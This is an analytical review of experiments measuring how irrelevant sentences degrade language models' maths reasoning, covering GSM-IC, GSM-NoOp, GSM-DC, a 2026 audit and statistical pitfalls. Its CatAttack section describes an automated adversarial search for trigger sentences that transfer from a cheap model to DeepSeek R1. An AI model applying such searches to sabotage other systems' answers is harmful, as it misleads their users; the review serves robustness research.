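# Distractibility of language models by irrelevant context, and whether it predicts other weaknesses

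## What distractibility is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt, which consists of a question and any instructions, documents or earlier conversation that come with it. Text in the prompt is irrelevant context if the correct answer would be the same without it. A distractor is a piece of irrelevant context that a researcher adds to a prompt to test its effect, and a model's distractibility is how much its answers change when researchers add distractors.

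Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a set of such tests, GSM-IC, out of school arithmetic problems. In one of them Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will turn 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The distractor comes just before the question: twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. (That would make him 14 at Claire's birth, which is odd but has no effect on Jessica's age.)

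OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the main model they used, gave 24 for the original problem but failed on the altered one with three kinds of prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, a worked example leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. With this prompt, the model subtracted 6 from 20 and answered 14. When the prompt told it to break the problem into smaller ones, it wrote a long, confused series of equations about the father and answered 2. When the prompt asked for a program, the program subtracted the six years instead of adding them, which gives 12. The father's age entered into the answer only in the second case. In the other two, the model got Jessica's age wrong without using the new number, so distraction covers more than using an irrelevant number.

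### Kinds of added material

Researchers have added everything from gibberish to documents that closely resemble the right source.

- Off-topic sentences have a subject of their own. GSM-IC has templates that supply somebody's shoe size, or the number of books they read in the past year.
- In-topic sentences stay with the subject of the problem, as the one about Claire's father does. GSM-Plus, another set of altered arithmetic problems, also uses sentences of this kind, according to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025).
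- A no-op clause looks relevant, often because it has a number in it, but requires no operation in the solution. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, give the example of a man who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them on the small side. He has 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both took away the five small ones and answered 185.
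- Meaningless strings carry no content that could bear on anything. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of random lowercase pseudo-words in front of each question.
- A hard negative resembles the useful material closely without answering the question. It matters most for retrieval, where a search step fetches documents and places them in the prompt for the model to answer from (retrieval-augmented generation), because search engines return near misses all the time. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, had a language model write hard negatives for each test question, and filtered out distractors that helped with the answer.
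- A competing instruction asks the model to do something other than answer the question. It is a borderline case.

The added text must really be irrelevant. Shi and colleagues checked their sentences by hand. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated their problems in a way that guarantees it. They first drew each problem as a graph in which every node is a quantity and every edge a dependency, such as "one more than". They fixed the path of quantities that leads to the answer, attached other quantities off that path, and then turned the graph into sentences. They defined a quantity as irrelevant if the solution path does not pass through it. This definition covers only problems that can be drawn as a graph, and the text is stilted because templates generate all of it.

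### Failures that resemble distraction

An added sentence can make the question ambiguous. In one GSM-IC problem, Kim plants cherry pits and sells some of the saplings, and the question is how many "she" has left. If the added sentence is about potatoes that Kim's mother plants, "she" could mean the mother. A model that then gives a different answer may have read the question that way, so Shi and colleagues replaced the pronoun with Kim's name. The kiwi problem is also less clear-cut than it looks. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a reader could suppose that the small fruit were not worth counting. This explanation is much weaker when the added text is a meaningless string. Zhang and colleagues had three judge models flag ambiguous questions, and found that ambiguity did not correlate with the size or direction of the change in a model's accuracy.

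Some questions have no sensible answer. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports that o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, "solved" 29% of nonsensical word problems when it should have declined to answer. This weakness appears without any added text, and we can infer little from it about how a model handles a sound question surrounded by irrelevant text.

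A false statement that contradicts the answer differs from irrelevant context. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and includes a page that says it is Sydney. A model that answers "Sydney" has relied on bad evidence about the question itself, and developers often want a model to prefer the documents in its prompt to what it learned in training. Falsehood also seems to have its own effect. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that counterfactual statements in the prompt consistently distracted models more than factual ones, so an experiment that includes false statements among its distractors will tend to overstate the effect of irrelevance. In one of the paper's examples, a true statement about something else helped. Asked to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, Llama-3.1-8B leaned towards "love" and "football", but when a sentence about Russia and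 Russian came first, it leaned towards "Spanish".

Distractibility differs from vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone hides in material the model was only meant to read, such as a web page or an email. In both cases the model fails by following a request, whereas an irrelevant sentence about shoe sizes contains no request to follow. If a study counts obedience to planted instructions as distractibility, the two weaknesses are linked by definition, and the study can't test whether they occur together.

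### The measures

Suppose a researcher has N base problems and k distractors for each. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the model solves problem i with distractor j, and 0 if it does not. Let A₀ be the model's accuracy on the N problems alone. Then:

- accuracy with distractors: A₁ = (1/Nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ
- accuracy drop = A₀ − A₁, in percentage points
- normalised accuracy = A₁ / A₀
- macro accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ₁ × xᵢ₂ × … × xᵢₖ)

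The product in the last line is 1 only if every factor is 1, so a base problem counts only if the model solves it with every distractor. Shi and colleagues, who introduced the macro score for GSM-IC, call A₁ the micro accuracy.

Here are invented results for five problems and four distractors, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Problem | Alone | Off-topic sentence | In-topic sentence | No-op clause | Meaningless strings | Right under all four |
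|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

The model solves four of the five problems without distractors (80%) and 14 of the 20 altered versions (70%). The accuracy drop is only 10 points and the normalised accuracy is 87.5%, but the macro accuracy is 20% because problem A is the only one for which the model solves all four altered versions.

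The measures differ in the same way on real results. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 fell from 95.0% on the base problems to 72.4% on the GSM-IC sample, a normalised accuracy of 76.2%, while its macro accuracy was 6.0%. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Without a worked example, the same model fell from 44.0% to 29.0%, which is a smaller drop in points (15.0 against 22.6) but a lower normalised accuracy (65.9%).

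Macro accuracy is useful to anyone concerned with the worst case, such as an adversary who can try one distractor after another. But it depends heavily on the number of distractors. The GSM-IC sample has about 40 altered versions of each base problem. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each version right would solve all 40 only about 67% of the time, and the same would be true of 40 attempts at the original problem with nothing added. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) reran an unchanged model on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 1.31% of the results flipped. Nearly all the flips came from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where the rate was 6.56%. A macro score should therefore be compared with the score from the same number of reruns without distractors. Otherwise, ordinary randomness will be mistaken for distraction.

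The accuracy drop has the opposite fault, because gains cancel losses. Problem E in the table, which the model solves only when gibberish comes first, makes the drop smaller without making the model more reliable. *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of generated logic problems, counts changes in each direction and finds that distractors spoil right answers more often than they correct wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues report instability (the average absolute change per question) and worst-tail degradation (the average loss among the tenth of questions with the largest losses).

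The size of a reported drop also depends on how a paper averages its scores. Lee and colleagues report a performance drop of "up to 80%". That figure comes from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average over eleven scores fell 26 points with hard negatives, from 32.4 to 6.3. The average is a harmonic mean, which a single very low score drags down, and one of this model's tool-use scores fell to 0.8. The ordinary mean of the same eleven scores fell from about 48 to 27, a smaller but still large relative loss of about 45%.

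All of these measures can depend on prompt length and on what counts as a right answer. Adding a distractor makes the prompt longer, which might itself lower accuracy. *QMFOL* tested for this by appending 600 tokens of filler to its clean problems. The filler had a minimal effect, so the paper attributes most of the loss to the distracting rules. Yang and colleagues score the final answer, the arithmetic of every step, and whether the reasoning uses only the quantities it needs. Final-answer scores fell less than the other two as distractors were added, so a study that marks only final answers can miss some of the effect.

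### Three questions

The size of the effect in current models varies widely across results published in 2026. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) stayed stable on four-step logic problems with 32 irrelevant rules added, although deepseek-r1:14b's accuracy fell to 0.650 at 64 rules. Zhang and colleagues found that meaningless text changed the overall accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5.5 by no more than 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. But hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 77.8 to 48.0 on the harmonic mean that Lee and colleagues use. These experiments used different models, distractors and scoring, so it is hard to say how much of the spread is due to the models.

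Distractibility may be one weakness or several that share a name. If a single weakness lay behind the failures with kiwis, pseudo-words and near-miss documents, models that did badly on one kind of test would tend to do badly on the others. Researchers would then call it a latent trait, meaning a property that can't be observed directly and is inferred from correlated scores on several tests. They would also have to show that it is more than the general capability factor, the single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models on ordinary benchmarks. Weak models do badly on most tests, which would produce a correlation even without a separate distractibility trait.

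Distractibility might also predict vulnerability to manipulation, jailbreaks and misleading documents. If the link were strong enough, a cheap set of arithmetic problems could help identify the models that most need expensive security testing.

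## Experiments that add irrelevant sentences to maths problems

The simplest way to test a model for distraction is to add irrelevant text to a problem it can solve and ask it again. Four experiments from 2023 to 2025 did this with maths problems, which suit this test because a program can check the answers. The experiments differ mainly in how the researchers obtained the added text, which affects what the results mean.

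### Which sentences do the most harm

Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They picked 100 problems that a model could solve with at least one of their prompts. Each problem takes two to seven steps, and 60 take only two.

"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" added one templated sentence to each maths problem, varying its topic, the person it mentioned and the number it contained. In one problem, Jeanne wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, she has 5 tickets, and the question is how many more she should buy. The added sentence could be on topic, such as how many kilometres someone rides to the bus station, or off topic, such as someone's shoe size. The person could be Jeanne's neighbour or someone unconnected to the problem, such as Ada. The number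 could be within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or well outside that range. The combinations gave 58,052 altered problems. In one of them the neighbour rides 8 kilometres, and 8 is also the right answer, so a model that merely copied the number from the added sentence would be marked correct.

They tested 4,000 of these problems on two OpenAI models from 2022. Accuracy fell with every kind of prompt. For code-davinci-002, it fell from 83.0% to 54.4% with the program-writing prompt, and from 94.0% to 77.5% with least-to-most prompting, which has the model solve smaller problems first. For the newer text-davinci-003, it fell from 80.0% to 68.4% with a chain-of-thought prompt.

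Before any remedy was tried, least-to-most prompting was also the most consistent method, solving 18 of the 100 base problems under every distractor in the sample. Shi and colleagues describe this as 18% of the problems the model could solve without distractors, but it had solved only 94 of the 100, so the share is 19%.

The three properties of the sentence mattered to very different degrees. These are the accuracies of code-davinci-002, in percent:

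| Added sentence | Chain of thought | Least-to-most | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-topic / off-topic | 63.1 / 80.7 | 70.8 / 83.4 | 44.1 / 63.5 |
| Name from the problem / new name | 68.3 / 76.6 | 77.0 / 78.2 | 50.7 / 58.4 |
| Number in range / out of range | 70.2 / 74.6 | 77.2 / 77.8 | 54.3 / 54.5 |

The topic of the added sentence changed accuracy by 13 to 19 points, the names in it by 1 to 8 points, and the size of its number hardly at all with two of the three prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that overlap in wording matters and the numbers do not, which roughly fits the results for this model. For text-davinci-003 with least-to-most prompting, however, even the topic changed accuracy by only 1.5 points.

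In one example, the model used an irrelevant in-topic sentence in its working. Maria's soap costs $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The irrelevant sentence is that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With least-to-most prompting, the model wrote that Maria buys soap every ten months, multiplied 8 by 10 and then by 12, and answered $960.

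Prompts that improved scores on ordinary problems did not always improve them on problems with irrelevant sentences added. When Shi and colleagues used four worked examples in the prompt instead of one, the score on ordinary GSM8K problems rose from 60.3% to 66.3%, but the score on altered problems that need more than two steps fell from 70.8% to 69.4%.

The choice of base problems probably inflates the drop in accuracy. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 95% of the 100 chosen problems but only about 60% of ordinary ones. The model must have only just managed some of the chosen problems, and it might have failed those after any change of wording, even a harmless paraphrase. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the comparison between in-topic and off-topic sentences, because both kinds were added to the same set of problems, so that comparison is better evidence that the content of the added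 sentences matters.

### Clauses that look useful

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues extended the idea of adding irrelevant details on the same topic as the problem. They created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates in which the names and numbers vary, then generating 50 versions of each. For GSM-NoOp, they added clauses to the templates that don't affect the answer, such as a remark that some kiwis were smaller than average, which led models to subtract those kiwis.

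In another of their examples, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. The question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The erasers come to $162 and the notebooks to $110, so with the paper he pays $291. Last year's prices don't affect this total. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, took 10% off every price and answered $261.90.

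They tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier. They also made a harder set with two extra clauses that the solution does need, which is a useful comparison because those clauses lengthen the problem too. Here are six of the models, with accuracies in percent:

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | Two needed clauses added | No-op clause added | Drop from the no-op clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
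| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma2b | 8.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

The paper's headline drop of up to 65% is in percentage points, measured from Phi-3-mini's score of 83.7% on the original GSM8K. Gemma2b's small drop isn't evidence that it resists distraction, because its accuracy was already very low.

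Adding one irrelevant clause to a problem lowered the stronger models' accuracy more than adding two relevant ones. GPT-4o lost about 7 points when the relevant clauses made its problems longer and harder, and 32 points when the irrelevant clause was added. Length and difficulty therefore can't account for most of the drop caused by the irrelevant clause. Several of the weakest models showed the opposite pattern, losing more accuracy on the harder problems.

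Some of the 25 rows are not independent results. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version differ by 20 points on GSM8K, but their scores match exactly on GSM-Symbolic and on GSM-NoOp, including the standard deviations. One row looks like a copy of the other, and some of the Gemma models have the same problem. This doesn't affect the results for the OpenAI models.

### Do the errors show pattern matching?

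Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a novel goal, which excludes repeating memorised steps. Based on these results, they suggest that language models don't reason in this sense, but match a problem to similar ones in their training data and reproduce the steps that went with those. School maths problems seldom contain unnecessary numbers, so a model that works this way would turn every number into an operation. The researchers report that models often took "discount" to mean multiplication, whatever the context.

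They also tried a prompt with eight worked versions of the same question, each without the extra clause. A reader who had just seen the solution eight times ought to notice that the new detail plays no part in it. For the main models they show, accuracy stayed about where it was. (Some models that were weaker on the ordinary problems did much better with this prompt, which the authors call notable and don't explain.)

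The errors do not appear to come from the examples in the prompt. The standard prompt contains eight GSM8K examples in which every number is needed, which might lead a model to use everything in a question. But when the researchers replaced these with examples that contained no-op clauses, Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

Even so, the inference goes further than the evidence. In Liam's case, o1-preview's steps were in order and its arithmetic was correct, but it calculated what he would have paid last year, a sensible calculation that the question didn't ask for. It failed to identify which facts the question called for, but the steps that followed look a good deal like reasoning. The wording also encourages the mistake, because "assuming" ties the inflation to the question. Another item asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some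 of each, and two OpenAI models left out the donated ones. A careful person might hesitate over both items, so later audits of the items are relevant here.

The drops in accuracy also range from 15 points for o1-preview to 63 for Phi-3-mini. Anyone who holds that models only match patterns and cannot reason has to explain this variation. The less affected models may match more abstract patterns, but that explanation is hard to distinguish from the view that models reason unreliably.

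GSM-IC doesn't settle the matter either. Its in-topic sentences did the most harm, which could be because familiar wording triggers familiar operations, or because models try to judge relevance and more often mistake in-topic details for relevant ones.

Part of the paper's evidence comes from smaller declines when the researchers changed only the names and numbers in a question. They concede in an appendix that these declines would not be statistically significant under a critic's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. Adding the no-op clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points, about seven times the standard deviation of its scores across the 50 versions of the test, so the dispute does not cast doubt on that result.

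### More distractors and longer problems

An added clause can always turn out to be relevant on some reading. Yang and colleagues avoided this in GSM-DC (2025) by building the problem and its distractors together as a graph of quantities. One of their problems asks how many meat markets there are on the Arts Campus. It contains five quantities:

| Quantity | How the problem defines it | Value | Needed? |
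|---|---|---|---|
| T&T supermarkets, Arts Campus | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Zion markets, Science Park | one more than the T&T supermarkets on the Arts Campus | 4 | yes |
| Meat markets, Arts Campus | four times the Zion markets in the Science Park | 16, written as 1 | yes |
| T&T supermarkets, Engineering Campus | 4 | 4 | no |
| Seafood supermarkets, Arts Campus | the sum of the first three quantities | 8, written as 3 | no |

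Yang and colleagues used arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so that large numbers would not cause errors.

In the graph, the needed quantities form a chain from the T&T supermarkets to the Zion markets to the meat markets. The number of seafood supermarkets depends on all three, but none of them depends on it, so changing it would not affect the number of meat markets. The distractor, the seafood supermarkets, is therefore closely connected to the solution but provably unnecessary for it.

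Because a program generates the graphs, the researchers could vary the number of distractors and the length of the solution separately. They tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. The prompt included five worked examples and a background section that stated the relevant dependencies. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct.

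All six models became less accurate as the number of distractors increased. On five-step problems, accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen for xAI's Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both models date from early 2025. Each condition had 100 problems, so drops this large would very rarely occur by chance.

The strict marking partly explains the low scores. If a model gets each of five steps right 84.5% of the time, independently, it gets all five right only 43% of the time. At 72% per step, it gets all five right 19% of the time. Grok's results are therefore consistent with a fairly moderate loss of reliability at each step.

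Yang and colleagues also fitted a formula to the errors. With m distractors and r reasoning steps, the error rate E grows roughly as a power of m:

E(m; r) ∝ m^δ(r)

The exponent δ measures how sensitive the model is to extra distractors. For Grok-3-Beta it rises from about 0.11 in two-step problems to about 0.49 in five-step problems, so extra distractors do more harm in longer problems. Taken literally, these exponents mean that doubling the distractors multiplies the errors by 1.08 at two steps and by 1.40 at five.

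The larger exponent doesn't fit the paper's reported scores, however. Going from one distractor to fifteen should multiply the errors by 15^0.49, or nearly four. Grok's error rate at five steps rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, and a rate of 57% can't quadruple. The curves do decline more steeply for longer problems, but the formula describes them loosely at best.

The path score depends only on which quantities the model used, while the step score also requires correct arithmetic. Subtracting the step score from the path score gives the share of problems in which the model used the right quantities but miscalculated.

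The detailed figures for this split come from one small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, which the researchers trained further on GSM-DC problems. The version trained only on problems without distractors solved 82.0% of new problems without distractors and 35.9% of those with them. Its path score with distractors was 41.3%, so most of its errors came from choosing the wrong information to use. It took a wrong path in about 59% of these problems, and in about 5% it took the right path but made an arithmetic mistake.

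They argue that distractors also disrupt the arithmetic. Once on the right path, this version calculated correctly 87% of the time, compared with 98% for a version trained with distractors. The gap is suggestive, but the difference in training could also explain it. A cleaner test would compare the same model's arithmetic on the right path with and without distractors.

The paper attributes the smaller fall in final-answer scores to the fixed answer format that the model learned from the examples. Chance may also have kept these scores up, since arithmetic modulo 5 has only five possible answers, and a model that makes a mistake will still give the right one about a fifth of the time.

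The comparison of six models has no condition without distractors, so it measures only the effect of adding more to a problem that already has one. It also has no control condition with filler text, so it can't separate distraction from the effect of a longer prompt.

### Sentences selected because they cause errors

In the first three experiments, the researchers decided what a distractor should look like before measuring its effect. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) instead used a method called CatAttack to search for additions that make a model fail. Their target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025.

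The search had several stages:

1. They gave 2,000 maths problems to DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that doesn't reason at length, and kept the 1,618 that it solved.
2. For each problem, GPT-4o proposed text to put before or after it. V3 answered, a third model marked the answer, and GPT-4o revised its text for up to 20 rounds.
3. The search beat V3 on 574 problems (35%).
4. They gave those 574 altered problems to R1, which got 114 wrong (20%).
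5. They checked the results by hand. Only about 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the original, and in about 80% of those R1's answer really was wrong.

If those percentages apply to all 114, roughly 55 genuine failures remain out of 1,618 problems. An automated search that gets credit whenever the answer changes will often change the question, even when its instructions forbid it, as happened in the 40% of cases where the meaning changed.

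From the survivors the researchers took three sentences that they could attach to any problem. One is advice to save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments. Another is the "interesting fact" that cats sleep for most of their lives. The third asks, "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They then tested these on 225 fresh problems with R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs. The figures are multiples of each model's ordinary error rate:

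| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Wrong with any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The cat sentence, which gave the paper its title, had no measurable effect on R1, although Rajeev and colleagues write in the abstract of this first version, from March 2025, that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The abstract also gives an increase of more than 300%, but a tripled rate is an increase of 200%. The sentence that raised R1's error rate the most is the least irrelevant of the three, because it suggests an answer. It doesn't change the correct answer, but following a hint is different from being distracted by a fact about cats.

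The bottom row counts a problem as a failure if the model gets it wrong with any of the three added sentences. R1's ordinary error rate was 1.5% (three or four problems in 225), and its combined rate was 4.5% (about ten). As with macro accuracy, though, a model has more chances to fail when it makes more attempts. If the error rate is 1.5% per attempt and errors are independent, a model that tries each problem three times with nothing added will fail at least once on 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%, of them. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so the true figure would be lower, but much of the tripling could still disappear in a comparison with three runs of the plain problem.

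The Decoder's news report *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* said that phrases such as the one about cats triple the error rates of advanced reasoning models. This credits the combined figure for several sentences to the cat sentence alone, which made no difference to R1.

Even when its statistics are sound, a search of this kind looks for large effects and doesn't measure the average one. GSM-IC estimates the average change in a model's error rate when a sentence from a defined set is added. CatAttack looks for sentences that raise the error rate by an unusually large amount. If three of a thousand irrelevant sentences doubled an error rate of 1.5% and the rest had no effect, the average error rate would be 1.5045%, and someone who sampled a few sentences would almost certainly miss the effect. Someone who searched thoroughly would find the three and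 could correctly report that irrelevant sentences can double the error rate.

The average is useful for judging how a model copes with the clutter in ordinary documents, and the worst case for judging how it copes with an opponent who has time to experiment. Such an opponent can search on a cheap model, because sentences found there can also work on an expensive one. Testing on new problems was the right precaution. A search picks sentences partly because they happened to work on the problems it used, and new problems remove that luck from the single-sentence figures. The three sentences are still not a fair sample of irrelevant text, because they were selected.

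The added sentences also made responses longer. OpenAI's o1 gave a response more than 1.5 times as long as its original one for 26.4% of the altered prompts, compared with 28.0% for R1 and 42.2% for the smaller model. Reasoning models' responses vary in length from one run to the next anyway, so these figures also need to be compared with reruns of the unaltered prompts.

### Cause and explanation

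All of these experiments isolate the effect of irrelevant text. The researcher chooses what to add and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged, and the model processes each version separately, so the first cannot affect its answer to the second. If accuracy falls by more than reruns of the same prompt would explain, the added text caused the fall. In documents collected from real use, the questions with more irrelevant text may also be harder for other reasons.

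The cause is the insertion as a whole, though, including its length and position. Finding out which features matter requires comparing it with a different insertion. Shi and colleagues also tested off-topic sentences, and Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested added clauses that the solution needs. These comparisons suggest that much of the harm comes from a distractor's apparent relevance.

A fall in accuracy doesn't show why a model used the added sentence, as two of R1's responses in the CatAttack paper illustrate. One problem was to find the length of a triangle's side, and R1 correctly answered 61 when nothing was added. With the suggestion of 175 added, it ran into a contradiction, noted that 175 was hinted at in the problem, and gave that as its answer. Another problem was to find the values of k for which a function is not monotonic (neither always rising nor always falling) on a certain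 interval. R1 also solved the original version of this problem. With the savings advice added, it noted that the interval has to lie where the function is defined, but then set that condition aside and gave too wide a range. Its written solution doesn't mention savings or 20%.

The two failures look the same in an error count. In the first, the model's output explicitly used the added text. In the second, the text may have disrupted the solution without leaving a trace, or R1 may have made an unrelated error. Even when the irrelevant number appears in the working, as with Maria's soap, we can see where it entered the calculation but not why. The model might have treated the detail as relevant because the problem included it, repeated a familiar sequence of steps, or mixed up who bought what. These explanations lead to different predictions. If the model treats every included detail as relevant,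 it should do better when the prompt warns that some aren't. If words such as "discount" trigger a familiar operation, the same fact in plainer words should cause fewer errors.

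## Replications and re-analyses with current models

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 32 points in 2024 when Mirzadeh and colleagues added one "no-op" clause, meant to be irrelevant, to each maths problem. Apple, where most of them worked, did not release the altered problems, so outsiders can't check whether the clauses are irrelevant. In 2026 other researchers rebuilt the test with clauses of their own.

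### An audit of the no-op clauses

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, used 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each template. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a no-op clause for each problem, modeled on the three examples in the original paper, which gave 945 usable items. The tests, run in March 2026, covered Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out. The post reports almost exactly the same drop in accuracy as the original.

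Two models, an Opus model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also labeled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 labeled only 117 of the 945 clauses (12.4%) as truly irrelevant. On the problems containing those 117 clauses, the three tested models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses differed significantly from zero.

The post gives six examples of GPT-5.5's decisions:

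| Added clause, shortened | Decision | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% discount on orders of 50 or more anchors | kept | none, because the order is smaller |
| Luis took 3 unpaid days off in February | kept | none, because the question is about a later total |
| 4 of the boys have sisters among the girls | kept | none |
| A review turned 3 of Qasim's three-pointers into two-pointers | rejected | plausibly lowers his total |
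| The price was €12 each in last month's sale | rejected | none, if the question is about today's price |
| The same bags held 8 kg each last season | rejected | none, if the question is about this season |

The replicators explain the models' errors as reasonable inferences, like the second reading of the kiwi problem. If someone mentions that 4 of the 20 apricots on a tree are unusually small, a model that leaves those 4 out of the count has done what the questioner seemed to want. The replicators found that accuracy fell only when a solver could sensibly use the extra fact in the calculation, as this explanation predicts.

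GPT-4o's result is the most informative because GPT-4o is an old model, yet it also did fine on the filtered items. Its drop disappeared because the items changed, whereas the replicators' statement that the original observations "no longer describe the current frontier" suggests that newer models have outgrown the problem.

The result is also evidence against the simplest version of the pattern-matching explanation, in which any unneeded number leads a model to perform an unneeded operation. If that were true, the 15% discount and the three days off would have misled the models too.

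### How far to trust the audit

The audited set has 117 questions, so a two-point difference is only two or three questions. With accuracy near 95%, chance alone can move the score by about 4 points either way, and the real margin is wider because some questions share a template. The results therefore rule out a true loss of 30 points, but not one of 4 or 5.

The two auditors also agreed poorly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.32. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the Opus auditor being less strict. It kept 36% of the clauses, or about 340, while GPT-5.5 kept 117. If kappa refers to the simple choice between keeping and rejecting a clause, these figures imply that Opus kept about 102 of GPT-5.5's 117 and about 240 that GPT-5.5 rejected. Because Opus kept so many more clauses, kappa could not have risen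 above about 0.40 even if Opus had kept all 117.

The three models' losses were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set. This is better evidence than the 117 items alone because it covers about 240 clauses that GPT-5.5 had rated doubtful. If GPT-4o lost about 32 points over all 945 problems, as in the original test, and nothing on the 36% that Opus kept, it must have lost about 50 points on the rest.

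A more serious difficulty is that models did the filtering. Suppose a problem asks what some goods cost today, and the added clause gives last month's sale price. A careful person would ignore the old price, but a distractible model might use it, and a distractible auditor might call the clause ambiguous for the same reason. The filter would then remove the clauses that mislead models, and the remaining problems would show no drop in accuracy, whether the original errors came from reasonable interpretations or from distraction. Using an auditor from another company, as the replicators did for the Claude models, helps only if different things mislead the two companies' models.

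GPT-5.5's decisions give some grounds for this worry. It kept the clause about Luis's days off in February but rejected the one about last month's price, although both describe an earlier period. The old price is a more tempting distractor because it gives a second value for a quantity the solution needs, but a solver who uses it for today's goods is still wrong. The clause about Qasim has the opposite fault, because if a review turned three of his baskets into two-pointers, his total is lower and the answer key is wrong. The large drop before filtering therefore combines the effects of wrong answer keys, ambiguous clauses and actual distraction, in unknown proportions.

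The scoring may have added to the drop. The replicators followed the original paper in taking the last number in a response as the answer, so a model that answered 190 kiwis and then remarked that the total would be 185 without the small ones would get no credit. Such remarks are most likely when a clause is ambiguous, so they would inflate the drop on just the ambiguous items.

Human raters could separate these causes. Ideally, several people would solve each problem without any hint that part of it is irrelevant, and only afterwards say whether the extra fact could matter. If nearly everyone gave the original answer and a model did not, the model was distracted. If people's answers split, and those who used the fact could defend doing so, the clause was ambiguous. Raters need to explain their answers because people get distracted too, so a person's wrong answer doesn't prove that a clause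 is ambiguous. The raters' agreement with one another could also be compared with the kappa of 0.32. If it was no better, the problem would be the clauses, and if it was high, the problem would be the auditors. Other researchers could run this check, since most adults can do school arithmetic and Benjamin Sturgeon has put the audited items on Hugging Face.

These results don't show how many of the original GSM-NoOp clauses were ambiguous. The replicators take the matching drops in accuracy as a sign that their unfiltered clauses resemble Apple's, but two sets of clauses can produce the same drop with different mixtures of wrong answer keys, ambiguity and distraction. The published examples about kiwis and inflation allow a second reading, so ambiguity probably caused some of the original drop. The audit makes the 32-point drop unreliable as a measure of distraction, but it doesn't establish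 the right figure.

### Statistical re-analyses

Most of the statistical criticism of GSM-Symbolic concerns its other main claim, that nearly all of the 25 models did worse when only the names and numbers in a problem were changed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran this comparison on 20 of the models. They left out OpenAI's four and a Microsoft model that they could not run on their hardware. They note in a footnote that the irrelevant clauses are outside the paper's scope, so their findings have no direct bearing on the no-op result.

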